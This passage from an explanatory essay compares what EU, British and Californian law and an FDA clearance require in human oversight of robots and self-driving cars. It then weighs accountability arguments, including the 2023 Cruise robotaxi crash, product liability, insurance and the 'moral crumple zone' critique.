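The laws separate four duties that people often combine under "human oversight":

| Machine and rule | Someone approves actions | Someone watches throughout | Someone can stop it | Who mainly answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI, Article 14 | Only for biometric identification | No, monitoring must be possible | Yes | Depends on other law |
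| Fixed robot, Machinery Regulation | No | No | Yes | Manufacturer for the design, employer for its use |
| Autonomous mobile robot, Machinery Regulation | No | No, but the link must be active | Yes, remotely | Manufacturer for the design, employer for its use |
| British car with a user-in-charge | No | No, but the user must respond to a demand | Yes, by taking over | Company behind the car, and the insurer |
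| British car without one | No | No | Depends on detailed rules | Company behind the car, operator and insurer |
| Driverless car in California | No | Status only, in testing | Company must respond to officials | Company |
| TSolution One, FDA clearance | Yes, the cutting plan | Yes | Yes, the surgeon | Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer |

The surgical example is the only one in which a person approves the physical work and watches all of it. A factory robot or a car on a public road can operate lawfully with nobody watching if its automatic protections work and the responsible company meets its duties. The strong form of the claim about oversight therefore doesn't describe what the law generally requires, but the weak form is closer, because the law often requires that someone can be reached or can stop the machine.

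### The argument from accountability

Some people think the law should require more, even after robots become more careful than people. Suppose such a robot scalds a dinner guest. The guest will want an explanation, compensation and assurance that it won't happen again, perhaps from a person who could have prevented it. Nobody can sue or punish the robot, and it can't make a sincere apology.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. If a machine learns and changes its behaviour, its maker and its user may lose that control, and it then seems unfair to blame either of them. Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions would close this gap, because each of those actions would be someone's decision.

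Approval may also prevent harm, since people tend to take more care over decisions that carry their name. Some decisions require permission as well as skill. A patient who agrees to an operation trusts a particular surgeon to decide what to do if something unexpected happens. A machine with better judgement would not automatically have the patient's consent to make that decision.

The argument works best for a few serious choices that leave time to think, and badly for a kitchen robot that makes thousands of small movements an hour. If a person approves "pour the tea", a guest can blame that person for the decision to pour, but not for a slip of the gripper half a second later.

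### How a company can answer for the harm

The main reply is that a company can be accountable without anyone supervising the machine live. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is a good test of this, because nobody was in the robotaxi and nobody had approved its movements. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

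The human driver fled. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman at least $8 million in a settlement. California suspended the company's driverless permits, its chief executive resigned, and it later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The authorities had no trouble identifying whom to hold responsible. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the supervisor in the car rather than Uber.

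In the Cruise case, the company's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. A company that holds all the recordings can hide what its machine did, so accountability depends on someone outside the company being able to get the recordings. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that certain software-based safety systems record their decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are only for authorities to check compliance, so a scalded guest would need another way to get the evidence.

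The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof that they were careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove. Matthias's responsibility gap matters less under such rules, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the robot's movement.

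Compensation also depends on someone being able to pay. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the cost from whoever was responsible. This works because drivers must have insurance. The law generally doesn't require insurance for home robots, so if a start-up went bankrupt, a guest injured by its robot could have a valid claim and nobody to pay it. Compulsory insurance would deal with that problem better than relying on a remote operator who could never pay the damages.

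Money may not satisfy a bereaved family, who may want a person to face them, admit what went wrong and, if the conduct was bad enough, go to prison. The British rules on safety information partly meet this wish by applying to senior managers, who usually have more influence over a fleet's safety than the person watching it. These managers can delay a release, pay for better brakes or take every robot out of service.

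### When the overseer only takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a harsher objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the company and its technology.

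A legal duty to keep a human in the loop could make this worse. Suppose a company assigns one person to approve 600 robot actions an hour, which leaves six seconds for each. If the person refuses too many, the company misses its targets and gives the job to someone else. After an accident, the log shows that this person approved the action. The company can blame them, even though their approval did not protect the victim, and the public may learn less about the staffing decision that made careful approval impossible.

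Defenders of oversight can answer that this is an objection to bad jobs, and that surgeons also take responsibility for work done with machines. But surgeons choose the plan, can refuse to operate and have the support of a professional body. A law that gave a robot's overseer a comparable position would have to guarantee enough time and information for each decision, and protection from dismissal for stopping the work. Article 26 comes closest because it requires that overseers have authority and support, but the Commission does not have to carry it over to machinery.
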